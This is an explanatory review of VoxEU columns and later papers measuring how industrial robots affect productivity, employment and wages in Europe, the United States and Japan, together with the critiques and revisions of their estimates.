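# VoxEU columns on industrial robots, jobs and wages

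## Robots and productivity in 17 countries: Graetz and Michaels

VoxEU is the website where the Centre for Economic Policy Research (CEPR), a European network of economists, publishes columns in which economists describe their own research. They give their main results in a page or two and leave the method to a longer paper, which often changes before a journal publishes it. From 2015, these columns included some of the first measurements of how industrial robots affect productivity, jobs and wages, and the results seemed to conflict.

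An industrial robot is a reprogrammable, multipurpose machine that does physical production tasks without a human operator. Most are stationary arms that weld, handle or assemble things in factories. Bosone, Gambacorta and colleagues (2026) point out in *Robots, ICT and employment* that the term excludes service robots, autonomous vehicles and digitally controlled heavy machinery. The International Federation of Robotics (IFR), the industry's trade body, surveys robot suppliers every year and publishes counts by country and industry. Most research on industrial robots uses these data, which count a small packing arm and a large welding robot as one robot each.

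Robots can raise or lower the demand for labour. Demand falls when machines take over tasks that workers did (the displacement effect). It rises when automation cuts costs and output grows (the productivity effect), and when new tasks appear in which people have the advantage (the reinstatement effect).

For years, the public debate relied on forecasts. In 2013, Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford estimated that 47% of US jobs were at risk from robots and computers, and their report drew heavy press attention, according to *Light and Shadow of the Digital Factory* (2024). Melanie Arntz and coauthors later put the figure at 9% by looking at the tasks inside each job instead of at whole occupations. Readers could learn little from such different estimates about what robots were already doing, and nobody had yet measured that across countries.

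### The panel and the model

In March 2015 Graetz and Michaels, economists at Uppsala University and the London School of Economics, published a first measurement in a VoxEU column. They combined the IFR data with EUKLEMS, a database of output, hours and pay by industry, for 14 industries, mostly in manufacturing, in 17 developed countries from 1993 to 2007. Over those years the price of robots, adjusted for quality, fell by around 80%, and the number of robots per hour worked rose by about 150%.

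In *Robots at Work*, slides for a conference in October 2015, Graetz and Michaels (2015) report an average of 0.58 robots per million hours worked in 1993. A million hours is roughly what 550 to 600 full-time workers work in a year. By 2007 the average had risen by 0.90, with increases of 2.7 in Germany and 0.97 in the United States.

Cheaper robots need not cost jobs even on paper. In the slides, a robot-using sector makes output $Y_R$ from robots $R$ and labour $L_R$:

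$$Y_R = \left[R^{(\sigma-1)/\sigma} + L_R^{(\sigma-1)/\sigma}\right]^{\sigma/(\sigma-1)}$$

Here σ measures how readily firms replace workers with robots when robots get cheaper, and ε measures how readily consumers switch to the sector's goods when those goods get cheaper. When the price of robots drops, firms use more robots per worker, output per worker rises, and the sector sells more at a lower price. Employment in the sector grows if ε is larger than σ and shrinks if it is smaller. So σ determines the size of the displacement effect and ε the size of the productivity effect. The model has no reinstatement effect. It also holds the total supply of labour fixed, so it predicts which sectors people work in but not how many people work.

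Graetz and Michaels regressed growth in output, hours or pay between 1993 and 2007 on the change in robots per hour worked, using 238 country-industry pairs. Because a few industries account for most of the robots, they replaced the change in robots per hour with its rank among the pairs, scaled from 0 to 1. An ordinary least squares regression that allows each country its own trend gives a coefficient of 0.57 for labour productivity, measured as value added per hour worked. This implies that productivity would grow 0.57 log points more in the top-ranked pair than in the bottom-ranked pair over the fourteen years, raising the ratio between them by a factor of about 1.8.

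### The replaceability instrument

That correlation could arise because industries that are thriving for other reasons have the money to buy robots. Economists address this problem with an instrument, a variable that shifts robot adoption but should affect productivity only through that adoption. Graetz and Michaels built one, which they called replaceability, from the work Americans did in 1980, before robots were common.

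1. They took the IFR's list of robot applications, such as welding, processing and assembling.
2. They marked an occupation in the US census as replaceable if its title contained one of those applications.
3. For each industry they computed the share of 1980 working hours that fell in replaceable occupations.
4. They used this share to predict how high each industry would rank in robot adoption after 1993, and related productivity growth to the predicted rank alone.

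The share predicts robot adoption well. With country trends, the F-statistic, a standard measure of an instrument's strength, is 109, compared with the usual minimum of 10. But the method also assumes that industries with many welders had no reason other than robots to grow faster than industries with many teachers, and nobody can test that directly.

To check indirectly whether robots explain the link between replaceability and productivity growth, Graetz and Michaels looked at growth before the robots came. Across all country-industry pairs, higher replaceability goes with faster productivity growth after 1993, with a coefficient of 1.13 and a standard error (a measure of statistical uncertainty) of 0.21. For the 72 pairs that still had no robots in 1993, the coefficient for growth from 1979 to 1993 was −0.11. This is somewhat reassuring, but the standard error of 0.63 is too large to rule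 out a fair-sized earlier trend. The difference between the two coefficients is nonetheless unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.03). For hours worked, the same comparison finds no clear difference between the two periods.

### Output, pay and hours

With the instrument, the coefficient for labour productivity rises from 0.57 to 0.91. Total factor productivity, the part of output that the quantities of labour and capital do not explain, also rises, and output prices fall, as the model predicts. Wages rise too, but with a much smaller coefficient of 0.08. The labour share, which is workers' share of the value produced, does not change significantly.

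Graetz and Michaels estimated that labour productivity in these economies would have been 5.1% lower in 2007 if the number of robots per hour worked had stayed at its 1993 level. That amounts to about 0.36 percentage points of labour productivity growth a year, or roughly a sixth of the total. In the column, they put this contribution on a par with those of railways in the nineteenth century and US highways in the twentieth, and noted that robots made up just over 2% of capital.

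Graetz and Michaels reported that robots had no significant effect on total hours worked. The ordinary regression supports this (0.03, with a standard error of 0.11), but the instrumented estimate in the October slides is −0.28 with a standard error of 0.13, which most economists would call a significant fall. Adding industry trends moves the instrumented estimate to −0.02, but its standard error of 0.64 is too large to rule out a large effect in either direction. It is safer to conclude that the method could not determine the effect on total hours than that robots left them unchanged.

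Hours worked by low-skilled workers fell with robot adoption (−0.21, standard error 0.08). The estimate for middle-skilled workers was negative but close to zero, and the estimate for high-skilled workers was positive but imprecise.

Some of these findings had changed by the time the *Review of Economics and Statistics* published the paper in 2018. The March 2015 abstract had reported some evidence that both low- and middle-skilled workers worked fewer hours. The accepted version reports losses only for low-skilled workers, whose share of employment falls. Its abstract no longer mentions higher wages, though the paper still reports them, and it adds lower output prices. The headline estimate barely changed, at 0.37 percentage points a year in the accepted version and 0.36 in the published abstract. Graetz and Michaels also added an instrument, the share of an industry's 1980 tasks that involved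 reaching and handling, because robot arms mostly do such tasks.

### Comparing carmakers with schools

In most of the 238 country-industry pairs, firms bought hardly any robots. Bekhtiar, Bittschi and Sellner (2021) based their critique in *Robots at Work?* on this fact, using code that Graetz and Michaels had shared. They first criticized the percentile ranking, which treats the step from the 5th percentile to the median as equal to the step from the median to the 95th. The lower step is 0.087 robots per million hours and the upper one is 7.823, almost 90 times as large.

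A regression on all 14 industries therefore depends heavily on the contrast between industries with robots and those without. In a version revised that December, Bekhtiar and colleagues estimated that manufacturing and mining added an average of 1.799 robots per million hours, while agriculture, construction, utilities and education added 0.032. Carmakers and schools differ in many ways besides their use of robots, including how much foreign competition they face. Economists would normally give each industry its own fixed effect, which removes whatever is constant about it. That isn't possible with the replaceability instrument, because each industry has the same value in every country.

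So Graetz and Michaels dropped the industries without robots and ran the estimates again. The table gives their instrumented results with all controls, and standard errors in brackets.

| Outcome | All 14 industries | Manufacturing and mining only |
|---|---|---|
| Labour productivity | 1.21 (0.31) | 0.61 (0.29) |
| Total factor productivity | 0.91 (0.22) | 0.72 (0.23) |
| Output prices | −0.88 (0.29) | −0.50 (0.30) |
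| Hours worked | −0.68 (0.32) | 0.62 (0.36) |
| Average wages | 0.05 (0.04) | −0.05 (0.01) |

The estimated gain in labour productivity halves but remains positive. The results for workers hold up much less well. The fall in hours becomes a rise that is not quite statistically significant. Bekhtiar and colleagues explain this reversal by noting that hours in manufacturing and mining shrank by about 16% over the period while hours in the other industries grew by about 2%, so any regression that pools the two groups will associate robots with falling hours. Wages now fall slightly. The loss for low-skilled workers disappears, and some estimates suggest a loss for middle-skilled workers instead.

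Graetz and Michaels's productivity result also calls for some caution, because it is statistically significant only when they control for the age of the workforce. To do that, they have to leave out Denmark, France, Ireland and Sweden, which lack age data. Without the age controls, the estimate is about 0.52 with a standard error of 0.32.

The critique also lowers the headline figure less than the table suggests. Bekhtiar and colleagues explain that the 5.1% came from an ordinary regression with industry trends, not from the much larger instrumented estimates. When they repeat the exercise on manufacturing and mining, they get 3.5%, or about 0.25 percentage points a year, which is still a lot for a technology used mostly in a few factory industries. The coefficient behind the two totals is nearly the same (0.35 in the 2015 slides, 0.37 in the critique), so the difference presumably comes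 from the industries with almost no robots, which had been assigned gains under the ranking.

Two further objections concern later years and the added instrument. In the February 2021 draft, Bekhtiar and colleagues found no significant effects on productivity, prices or wages within manufacturing for 2008–2015, and suggested that the main impact of robots was already over. They later backed away from this. The revised version starts in 2010 because the financial crisis appeared to lower the earlier estimates. Its productivity estimate for manufacturing and mining is 0.75, slightly above the 1993–2007 estimate, but with a standard error of 0.56 it is not significant, so the evidence for the later period is inconclusive. Bekhtiar and colleagues (2024) published the critique in the *Journal of Applied Econometrics*, and their replication notes show that the journal version also starts in 2010.

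The reaching-and-handling instrument is less reliable than replaceability because it fails a test of monotonicity that replaceability passes. A monotonic instrument pushes adoption in the same direction everywhere. Across all 14 industries, more reaching and handling in 1980 is associated with more robots later, but within manufacturing it is associated with fewer. The manufacturing result makes no sense if these are the tasks that robots take over, and it turns the estimated effect on productivity negative. Graetz and Michaels do not appear to have published a reply on any of these points.

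### Later tests in Europe and Japan

Other samples should help, since the results depend so much on which industries are included. In a February 2020 VoxEU column, Klenert, Fernández-Macías and Antón-Pérez looked at 14 EU countries from 1995 to 2015, using employment figures from the EU Labour Force Survey. One more robot per 1,000 workers was associated with 1.3% higher employment, and they found no evidence of harm to low-skilled workers. They controlled for fixed differences between country-sector pairs, which the replaceability instrument does not allow. But they found no convincing instrument of their own and said they could not claim causation. A competitive industry may well buy robots and hire people at the same time, which alone could produce the 1.3% figure.

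Japanese data are better suited to identifying the causal effects of robots. Japan's factories adopted robots earlier than those of other rich countries and bought almost all of them from domestic makers, and the available data include robot prices. Adachi, Kawaguchi and Saito described their method in a February 2021 column that RIETI, a Japanese research institute, republished. They use the price of each industry's typical robots as the instrument. Welding robots, used by carmakers, became much cheaper, while the price of the assembly robots used by electronics firms barely changed.

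A 1% fall in that price raised robot adoption by 1.54% and employment by 0.44%, which implies that a 1% increase in robots raised employment by about 0.28%. In the published paper, *Robots and Employment*, Adachi, Kawaguchi and Saito (2024) attribute this to higher productivity and a larger scale of production, which is the case where ε exceeds σ. Japanese carmakers and electronics firms export much of what they make, so lower costs could win them many more sales.

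The instrument is open to doubt because the robot makers were domestic. A boom in car production might have made welding robots cheaper by letting their makers produce at scale, in which case causation would again run partly backwards. The team also compared local labour markets and found that one more robot per 1,000 workers raised employment by 2.2%, whereas Acemoglu and Restrepo's comparable estimate for the United States was a fall of 1.6%. Employment outside manufacturing did not change, so they suggested that robots kept workers from leaving for other regions. If so, part of the employment each region gained was lost by other regions. Hours per worker fell and hourly wages rose.

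In the most recent test, a working paper for the Bank for International Settlements published in March 2026, Bosone and colleagues tried to explain why the estimated effect of robots on employment is positive in some studies and negative in others. They covered 20 EU countries from 1995 to 2020. Averaged over all sectors, robot adoption had no significant relation to employment. They then separated the sectors that had robots in 1995 from those that had none, and let the effect vary with investment in information and communication technology (ICT).

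In sectors that began without robots, a one-standard-deviation increase in robots per employee was associated with annual employment growth 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points higher, and the difference was larger where ICT investment was high. In sectors that already had robots, the same increase was associated with growth 0.8 points higher where ICT investment was low and 0.4 points lower where it was high. Bosone and colleagues interpret this as a tipping point: plants need new staff when they first install robots, but the robots replace workers once staff know how to use them.

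The explanation is plausible, but the evidence is thin because it consists of correlations without an instrumental variable. One standard deviation is about seven robots per 100 employees, nearly twice what a sector at the 90th percentile of adoption added in 25 years, so the effect in a typical sector would be far smaller. The job losses become statistically significant only when yearly ICT investment exceeds 1.4% of fixed assets, which is true of 5% of the sample. The figure of −0.4 is for sectors that invest about 1.1%, so it is not statistically significant.

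The 1995 baseline is also unreliable. The study records no robots that year in more than three quarters of its country-sector pairs, and Belgium appears to be at zero throughout. Yet Graetz and Michaels had Belgium among the three most robot-intensive of their 17 countries in 1993, with 1.2 robots per million hours. If some of those zeros are gaps in the early IFR data, the split between sectors with and without robots partly reflects how well countries kept records.

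## Robots and jobs in US commuting zones: Acemoglu and Restrepo

In an April 2017 VoxEU column, Acemoglu and Restrepo, economists at MIT and Boston University, tried to capture effects that comparisons between industries miss. A laid-off welder may find work in a warehouse, and a restaurant near the plant may close because its customers have less to spend. The two economists therefore compared the 722 commuting zones of the continental United States, which are groups of counties within which most people both live and work. Between 1990 and 2007, employment and wages fell in zones whose industries adopted more robots, relative to other zones.

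### The task model

The published version, Acemoglu and Restrepo's *Robots and Jobs* (2020), starts from a model in which each industry has to complete a fixed set of tasks to make its product. Robots can do a share θ of the tasks, and workers must do the others. Advances in robotics raise θ, which moves the boundary between the two. The change in employment $L_i$ in industry *i* of a commuting zone is then

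$$d\ln L_i = -\frac{d\theta_i}{1-\theta_i} + \frac{1}{\alpha}\,d\ln Y - \left(\varepsilon + \frac{1}{\alpha} - 1\right) d\ln P_i$$

Here $Y$ is the zone's total output, $P_i$ is the price of the industry's product, and α is the weight of tasks in production, as opposed to buildings and other capital. As in Graetz and Michaels's model, ε measures how readily consumers switch to goods that get cheaper. (Acemoglu and Restrepo use other letters.)

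The first term is the displacement effect. If workers do 80% of the tasks and robots take over another four percentage points, the industry needs 5% fewer workers for the same output (0.04 divided by 0.80). The second term is the productivity effect, which here raises hiring in every local industry for the tasks that robots can't do. The third term is a composition effect. Automation lowers the industry's price, so $d\ln P_i$ is negative, and the term as a whole is positive because customers move towards the cheaper product. Across a whole zone, this effect matters only if the automating industries' labour intensity is unusually high or low. Acemoglu and Restrepo found almost no correlation between an industry's labour share and its later use of robots, so they set the composition effect aside.

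Whether the sum is positive or negative depends mostly on how much cheaper a robot is than the workers it replaces. A robot that costs only slightly less than workers displaces as many of them as a very cheap one, but it hardly lowers prices, so it creates little new demand to offset the loss. In the model, investment in ordinary machinery, or in better robots for tasks that robots already do, takes no tasks from workers and always raises wages and employment. The model does not include new tasks for displaced workers.

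### Measuring exposure

Nobody has data on robots by commuting zone, so Acemoglu and Restrepo predicted each zone's adoption from its mix of industries. For each of 19 industries they took the robots added between 1993 and 2007 per thousand workers, and subtracted those the industry would have needed simply to grow at its old level of automation:

$$A_i = \frac{M_{i,2007}-M_{i,1993}}{L_{i,1990}} - g_i\,\frac{M_{i,1993}}{L_{i,1990}}$$

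$M$ is the number of robots, $L$ the number of workers and $g$ the growth of output. If an industry doubles both its output and its robots, it has not automated any further, and its adjusted adoption is zero. Few industries had many robots in 1993, so the adjustment changes little outside electronics.

A zone's exposure is the sum of these figures, each multiplied by the industry's share $\ell_{ci}$ of local employment:

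$$\text{Exposure}_c = \sum_{i=1}^{19} \ell_{ci}\,A_i$$

Economists call this a shift-share measure. If 20% of a zone's jobs are in an industry that adds 10 robots per thousand workers, and its other industries add none, the zone's exposure is 0.2 × 10 = 2 robots per thousand workers. Pittsburgh's exposure exceeds Omaha's by about one robot per thousand workers, and Detroit's exceeds West Palm Beach's by about nine.

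American adoption figures would be misleading because US firms may buy robots in response to the same problems that eliminate jobs. Carmakers might automate because their unions win higher wages, or hold back because Detroit is in recession. Acemoglu and Restrepo therefore used average adoption in Denmark, Finland, France, Italy and Sweden, which were ahead of the United States in robotics, as an instrument for American adoption. They left out Germany because it was so far ahead that its path seemed a poor guide to American adoption. They used the industry mix from 1970, before robots could have altered it.

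This removes purely American causes of robot buying, but not shocks that hit the same industry on both continents. The American data are also limited, because the IFR has no breakdown of US robots by industry before 2004, and the main estimates extend three years of data to cover fourteen.

### Local losses and the checks on them

In the 2020 paper, one more robot per thousand workers lowers a zone's employment-to-population ratio by 0.39 percentage points (standard error 0.09) and its hourly wages by 0.77% (standard error 0.15), relative to other zones. The ratio counts only private-sector employees. The invented zone with an exposure of 2 would end up with an employment ratio about 0.78 points lower, and wages about 1.5% lower, than a zone with no exposure. Its employment could still have grown, but by less than in the zone with no exposure.

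Exposed zones might have been in decline anyway. To check, Acemoglu and Restrepo tested whether exposure after 1993 was related to changes between 1970 and 1990. For employment, they found a coefficient of 0.006 with a standard error of 0.07. The same kind of regression, which uses European adoption directly, gives an estimate of −0.45 for 1990–2007. A decline of that size before 1990 would have shown up clearly, so this test is much more convincing than the one Graetz and Michaels could run on their industries.

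Chinese imports do not appear to explain the estimated effect of robots on employment. They eliminated many American factory jobs in the same years, but mostly in different industries. Within manufacturing, the correlation between robot adoption and growth in imports from China is −0.39. Controlling for Chinese imports and routine jobs changes the employment estimate only from −0.43 to −0.45. Output also grew faster in the industries that adopted more robots, which suggests that these industries were not simply in decline.

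The result depends on whether the regression controls for the decline of textiles, paper and printing, which used few robots and shrank for other reasons, such as offshoring and digital media. Without this control, the estimated employment loss is about 30% smaller.

The car industry is a bigger worry because its share of local jobs explains 67% of the differences in exposure between zones, so anything else that hurt car towns after 1990 could be mistaken for an effect of robots. Acemoglu and Restrepo split exposure into a part from cars and a part from everything else. With full controls, the employment coefficient is −0.46 for cars and −0.37 for everything else, and the latter is more than three times its standard error. Dropping the ten most exposed zones, most of them in Michigan, makes the overall estimate larger. These checks suggest that the car industry does not account for the whole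 result, though Acemoglu and Restrepo concede that other shocks to car-making areas could affect its size.

### Who lost

Most of the workers who lost out were in blue-collar occupations, such as machinists, assemblers, welders and people who move materials. Employment fell outside manufacturing too, in construction, retail and personal services, which depend on local spending. Together, these losses were larger than those in manufacturing. Men lost more than women (0.57 points against 0.34), mainly in manufacturing, while women's losses were greater outside it.

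About three-quarters of the additional people without jobs stopped looking for work, and more people drew retirement and disability benefits. Few seem to have moved away, although the migration estimates are imprecise. Wages fell mainly in the bottom third of the distribution, but among people without a college degree the declines extended to the 85th percentile.

No education group gained, not even people with master's degrees or doctorates, which surprised Acemoglu and Restrepo. They suggest that local services also needed fewer highly educated workers, or that robots, unlike computers, do little to make such workers more productive.

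### From commuting zones to the country

A regression across zones can't measure effects that robots have on all zones at once. If robots in Michigan make cars cheaper, drivers in Oregon have money left over, and spending some of it creates jobs in Oregon. In the regression, that gain would show up as part of Michigan's relative loss. Profits from robots also go to shareholders all over the country. Acemoglu and Restrepo therefore needed a model of how zones trade with one another to estimate the national effect from the local ones.

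Acemoglu and Restrepo took several of the model's values from outside evidence, for example that a robot does the work of three people and that using robots cuts costs by about 30%. They then chose how strongly the supply of labour responds to wages, and how easily zones can get more robot services, so that the model reproduced the two local estimates. With those values, they computed what happens when robots spread everywhere.

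The 2017 column gave a range because it used two versions of the model. One allowed for trade between zones and produced the larger losses. The other also allowed for local services losing customers and produced losses about half as big. The 2020 paper gives a single preferred estimate that includes both effects.

| Effect of one more robot per thousand workers | Column, April 2017 | Paper, 2020 |
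|---|---|---|
| Local employment ratio | −0.37 points | −0.39 points |
| Local wages | −0.73% | −0.77% |
| Local jobs lost per robot | 6.2 | about 6 |
| National employment ratio | −0.18 to −0.34 points | −0.2 points |
| National wages | −0.25% to −0.5% | −0.42% |
| National jobs lost per robot | about 3 (lower estimate) | 3.3 |
| Total US jobs lost | 360,000 to 670,000 | about 400,000 |

The local estimates changed little over three years of revision. The final national estimates were near the bottom of the original range for employment and nearer the top for wages.

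The estimated fall in employment works out to about 3.3 jobs lost per robot. One more robot per thousand workers means 0.6 more robots per thousand people, because many people don't work. The employment ratio falls by 0.2 percentage points, or two jobs per thousand people, and two divided by 0.6 is 3.3. American industry added about 120,000 robots over the period, which at that rate means about 400,000 jobs lost. The figure of 3.3 includes shop assistants and builders who lost work when local spending fell, so it doesn't mean that one robot does the work of 3.3 people on the factory floor.

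The effect also seems to change over time. When Acemoglu and Restrepo extended the period to 2014, the local employment loss shrank to 0.25 points per robot per thousand workers, and the wage loss grew to 1.13%. They suggest that employers rehired some people as wages kept falling in exposed zones.

### Is the national figure believable?

The month after the column, two economists at the Economic Policy Institute, a Washington think tank, published *The zombie robot argument lurches on* (Mishel and Bivens 2017), which attacked the national estimate and the press coverage of it. They accepted the local estimates as high-quality work. But they objected that the national figure came from a model, and that the model assumed that there was full employment in both 1990 and 2007 and that supply and demand alone set wages.

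The model leaves out the effect of total spending on employment, which matters if the economy has slack. Robots that displace union members may also weaken the union and so lower wages, and using the model to interpret that fall would be misleading. Acemoglu and Restrepo's own results lend some support to this criticism, because exposed zones had more people looking for work without finding it, which shouldn't happen in a labour market that always clears. The bias could go either way, though. Mishel and Bivens point out that robots may shift income to wealthy owners who save more of it, and the resulting weak spending would make the job losses worse.

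They also argued that the effect was small even if the estimates were right. The top estimate of 670,000 jobs lost over 17 years comes to about 40,000 a year, or 2% of net job growth in recent years. By their calculation, trade with China eliminated four times as many jobs per year as robots did after 1999. Acemoglu and Restrepo had also found that other investment, including information technology, had a neutral or positive effect on jobs, so automation in the broad sense might have helped workers.

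Acemoglu and Restrepo do not answer the critique by name, but their 2020 paper covers some of the same ground. They advise more caution about the national figures than the local ones, and report that reasonable changes to the main parameters make little difference. But they still assume that the labour market clears when they make those changes, so the results don't answer the central objection. The local estimates are much better evidence than the national ones, and the 400,000 figure is best read as a rough order of magnitude.

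The size of the effect is hardly disputed. The column described the losses so far as limited, and the 2020 paper puts the effect of Chinese imports at 2.5 times that of robots. Mishel and Bivens's last point is weaker, because Acemoglu and Restrepo's model predicts that investment which takes no tasks from workers will help them. A good record for computers is therefore not evidence against a bad one for robots.

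### The same method in Europe, and a different one for wages

Chiacchio, Petropoulos and Pichler (2018), in *The impact of industrial robots on EU employment and wages*, applied the method to 116 regions of Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain and Sweden between 1995 and 2007. These six countries had 85.5% of the EU's industrial robots. One more robot per thousand workers lowered the regional employment rate by 0.16 to 0.20 percentage points. The losses were clearest among men, young people and those with a mid-level education. They found no robust effect on wages.

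The range is a local estimate, so it should be compared with the American local estimates of 0.37 or 0.39 points, not with the national figure it happens to match. Per robot, the European loss was about half the American one. The European data are rougher, though, because Chiacchio and colleagues had to estimate German regional employment for 1995 from national data and the regional pattern of 1999. Most wage data also covered only larger areas, so an effect on pay would be hard to detect.

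Their instruments are also less persuasive. One is robot adoption in Denmark and the United Kingdom, much like the American design. The other is the strictness of each country's employment protection law, which could easily affect employment regardless of robots. A separate study of Germany alone, with a similar design, found no overall loss of jobs.

A later VoxEU column on American wages, Adachi's *Robots and wage polarisation* (August 2024), instead used changes in the cost of Japanese robots to estimate how easily robots replace workers in each occupation. This is usually measured by the elasticity of substitution, which reaches 3 for production workers and people who move materials. When robots become 1% cheaper relative to these workers, firms raise the ratio of robots to workers by about 3%. Other capital goods replace labour much less readily.

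Adachi put these estimates into a model of the US economy and concluded that robots slowed wage growth in mid-level occupations between 1990 and 2007. This contributed to a 6.4% rise in the ratio of 90th-percentile to median wages. It is unclear from the column whether robots account for all of that rise. If they do, the effect is surprisingly large next to the 0.42% fall in average wages that Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate, even allowing for how unevenly robots affect occupations. In both studies, factory workers bore much of the harm.

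### The forecast for 2025

The 2017 column put the number of industrial robots in the world at 1.5 to 1.75 million and cited a Boston Consulting Group forecast that it could reach 4 to 6 million by 2025. The number reached 5 million in 2025, within the forecast range, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (September 2026).

In the column's most aggressive scenario, where the world's stock of robots quadrupled, the US employment ratio would be 0.94 to 1.76 percentage points lower by 2025 and wage growth 1.3 to 2.6% lower. The 2020 paper reduced the employment estimate to about one percentage point and explained that the scenario meant 5.25 more robots per thousand American workers. Each additional robot per thousand workers equals 120,000 robots, so the scenario implies about 630,000 more robots in the US.

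The United States did not install anywhere near that many. China accounted for 59% of new installations in 2025. American factories installed almost 38,500 robots that year, the third-highest number on record. Even ten years at that pace would add only 385,000 robots, or about 3.2 per thousand workers. Multiplying that by 0.2 gives a fall in the employment ratio of a little over 0.6 points, close to the paper's conservative scenario. The true increase in robots must have been smaller, because firms also scrapped old ones.

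Even this lower figure rests on the assumption that a robot installed in 2025 eliminates as many jobs as one installed in 2000. The estimates that run to 2014 show a smaller employment loss, which is a reason to doubt that assumption, and Acemoglu and Restrepo warned that the effect might change once robots became common.

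## Jobs that moved: German workers and Spanish firms

By 2014 Germany had 7.6 robots per thousand workers, against 1.6 in the United States, yet about a quarter of its employees worked in manufacturing, compared with less than 9% in the US. If each German robot had eliminated as many jobs as an American one, the losses would have been easy to see. In September 2017 Dauth, Findeisen, Südekum and Woessner reported in a VoxEU column, which RIETI republished, that robots had not changed total employment in Germany.

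### Factory losses and service gains

The team applied Acemoglu and Restrepo's exposure measure to German local labour markets from 1994 to 2014. They estimated that each additional robot eliminated two manufacturing jobs, for a total of about 275,000, or 23% of the decline in manufacturing employment. New jobs outside manufacturing offset the entire loss.

In the final paper, *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots*, Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues (2021) estimate that 1.7 factory jobs were lost and 2.0 jobs gained elsewhere per robot. The net gain of 0.3 jobs has a standard error of 1.1 or 2.2 jobs, depending on the method. Either way, the data rule out a local loss of six jobs per robot, the figure Acemoglu and Restrepo found in the United States.

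The German estimates of factory job losses and service job gains are less certain than the estimate of their net effect. Regions with similar industries tend to have similar outcomes, and once the standard errors allow for this, neither the factory loss nor the service gain is statistically significant. The estimated factory loss also shrinks by more than two-thirds if the data stop in 2007, when the main American estimates end.

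Nearly 90% of the service gain was in business services such as IT, cleaning and security, and almost all of it came from robots in the car industry. Robots in other industries reduced factory jobs by about as much but added hardly any service jobs. As with Japan's exporters, lower costs may have raised German carmakers' sales enough that they needed more suppliers. Outsourcing could also explain part of the gain, because a carmaker that hands its cleaning to a contractor moves jobs from manufacturing to services without creating any.

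### Who bore the change

For the column, the team also followed the careers of about one million manufacturing workers. Those in industries that added more robots were more likely to stay with their employer. Factories shrank mainly because they hired fewer young people.

The table gives the 2021 estimates of how one more robot per thousand workers affects manufacturing employment, as a percentage of its 1994 level. The rows show where the workers were in 1994, and the last two columns split regions by the share of workers who belonged to a union.

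| Position in 1994 | All regions | Strong unions | Weak unions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same plant as in 2014 | +0.17 | +0.26 | +0.13 |
| Another factory | −0.25 | −0.26 | −0.29 |
| Not yet in the labour market | −0.25 | −0.13 | −0.42 |
| Services, another region or out of work | −0.14 | −0.12 | −0.17 |
| Total | −0.47 | −0.26 | −0.75 |

New entrants account for just over half of the total loss. They started their careers in services rather than losing jobs they already had. Young workers in exposed regions also became more likely to hold a degree and less likely to have an apprenticeship, so it is unclear whether they ended up worse off.

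The findings on pay changed considerably between the column and the final paper. In 2017 the team reported lower earnings for low-skilled and especially medium-skilled workers and higher earnings for the highly skilled. They suggested that unions and works councils, the elected bodies that represent employees within a plant, had accepted lower wages to save jobs. The abstract of the underlying paper, *German Robots* (Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues, 2017), described the same trade-off. The August 2018 draft, *Adjusting to Robots* (Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues, 2018), stressed that many workers had switched occupations within the same firm.

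The 2021 paper finds almost no effect on average earnings and no evidence that robots favour skilled workers. Its estimates are still negative for workers without a degree and positive for graduates, but the margins of error are too wide to settle the question. The differences between occupations are clearer. Over 20 years, machine operators in heavily exposed industries lost about 41% of one year's pay compared with those in lightly exposed ones.

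Dauth and colleagues conclude that workers who stayed at their plant gained, mostly by taking on new tasks, while those who had to leave lost. The gain seems to come from staying longer rather than from better pay. One more robot per thousand workers adds 8.4 days at the original plant over the 20 years. At 1994 pay, those days would be worth 2.3% of a year's earnings, slightly more than the estimated 2.1% rise in earnings there.

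The evidence on unions is suggestive at best. Factory losses were three times as large where unions were weak, but the gap is only about as large as its standard error. The paper also concludes that protecting existing workers shifts the losses onto the young. The table doesn't support this, because young entrants lost less where unions were strong.

### Adopting firms and their rivals

These studies used IFR data, which count robots by industry and don't show which firms bought them. In a 2019 VoxEU column, Koch, Manuylov and Smolka used an annual survey of about 1,900 Spanish manufacturers that records whether each firm uses robots. From 1998 to 2016, employment grew by over 50% at firms that had adopted robots by 1998 and fell by more than 20% at firms that never adopted them.

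Robots don't explain all of that gap, since the adopters were already larger, more productive and more likely to export. Koch, Manuylov and Smolka therefore compared changes at adopters with changes at similar firms that had no robots. Within four years of adoption, output was 20–25% higher and employment about 10% higher. Average wages didn't change, and labour's share of costs fell by 5 to 7 percentage points.

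When robot users' share of an industry's sales rises from zero to one half, firms without robots in that industry lose 10% of their jobs. Suppose an industry has 1,000 workers, and the firms employing half of them adopt robots and come to make half the sales. On the Spanish estimates, the adopters add 50 jobs, the other firms lose 50, and total employment stays the same.

Even the 10% gain at adopters may be too high. The estimate compares adopters with firms without robots, and some of those firms shrank because the adopters took their customers. Those losses make the adopters' gain look larger.

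Total factor productivity in the sample also tripled between 1990 and 2016, and Koch, Manuylov and Smolka estimate that it would only have doubled without robots. A third of the difference came from workers moving to the more productive adopters. These figures cover firms that were in the survey throughout, so they leave out any that closed.

### Two French answers

In *Competing with Robots*, Acemoglu, Lelarge and Restrepo (2020) estimated the effect on whole industries. They used a government survey, suppliers' client lists, customs records and tax files to identify which of 55,390 French manufacturers bought robots. Only 598 firms did so between 2010 and 2015, but these firms had a fifth of manufacturing jobs. Hours worked at these firms grew by 10.9% more than at comparable firms.

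To measure the effect on rivals, they compared firms in the same main industry whose products competed to different degrees with those of robot users. When the share of sales held by robot-using competitors rises by 10 percentage points, a firm's employment falls by 2.5%. At the average level of adoption, adopters' growth raised industry employment by 0.7% and losses at competing firms lowered it by 3.9%, for a net fall of 3.2%.

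This total depends on how much weight large firms get. The 3.2% comes from estimates that weight each firm by its employment, which is the natural choice for an industry total. When every firm counts equally, adopters gain more and competitors lose less, and the total becomes a rise of about 0.5%. Both figures leave out jobs that cheaper goods might create in other industries. In the published abstract, Acemoglu and colleagues call the result a negative association, which is fair because they had no instrument for a firm's decision to buy robots.

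In *What Are the Labor and Product Market Effects of Automation?*, Jaravel, Aghion and colleagues (2020) found the opposite for French manufacturing between 1994 and 2015. They found that automation raised employment in plants, firms and whole industries, even for unskilled workers. A 1% increase in automation raised employment by 0.28% and sales by 0.37%, and lowered prices by 0.05%. They did have an instrument, based on productivity gains at the foreign suppliers from which French firms already bought equipment.

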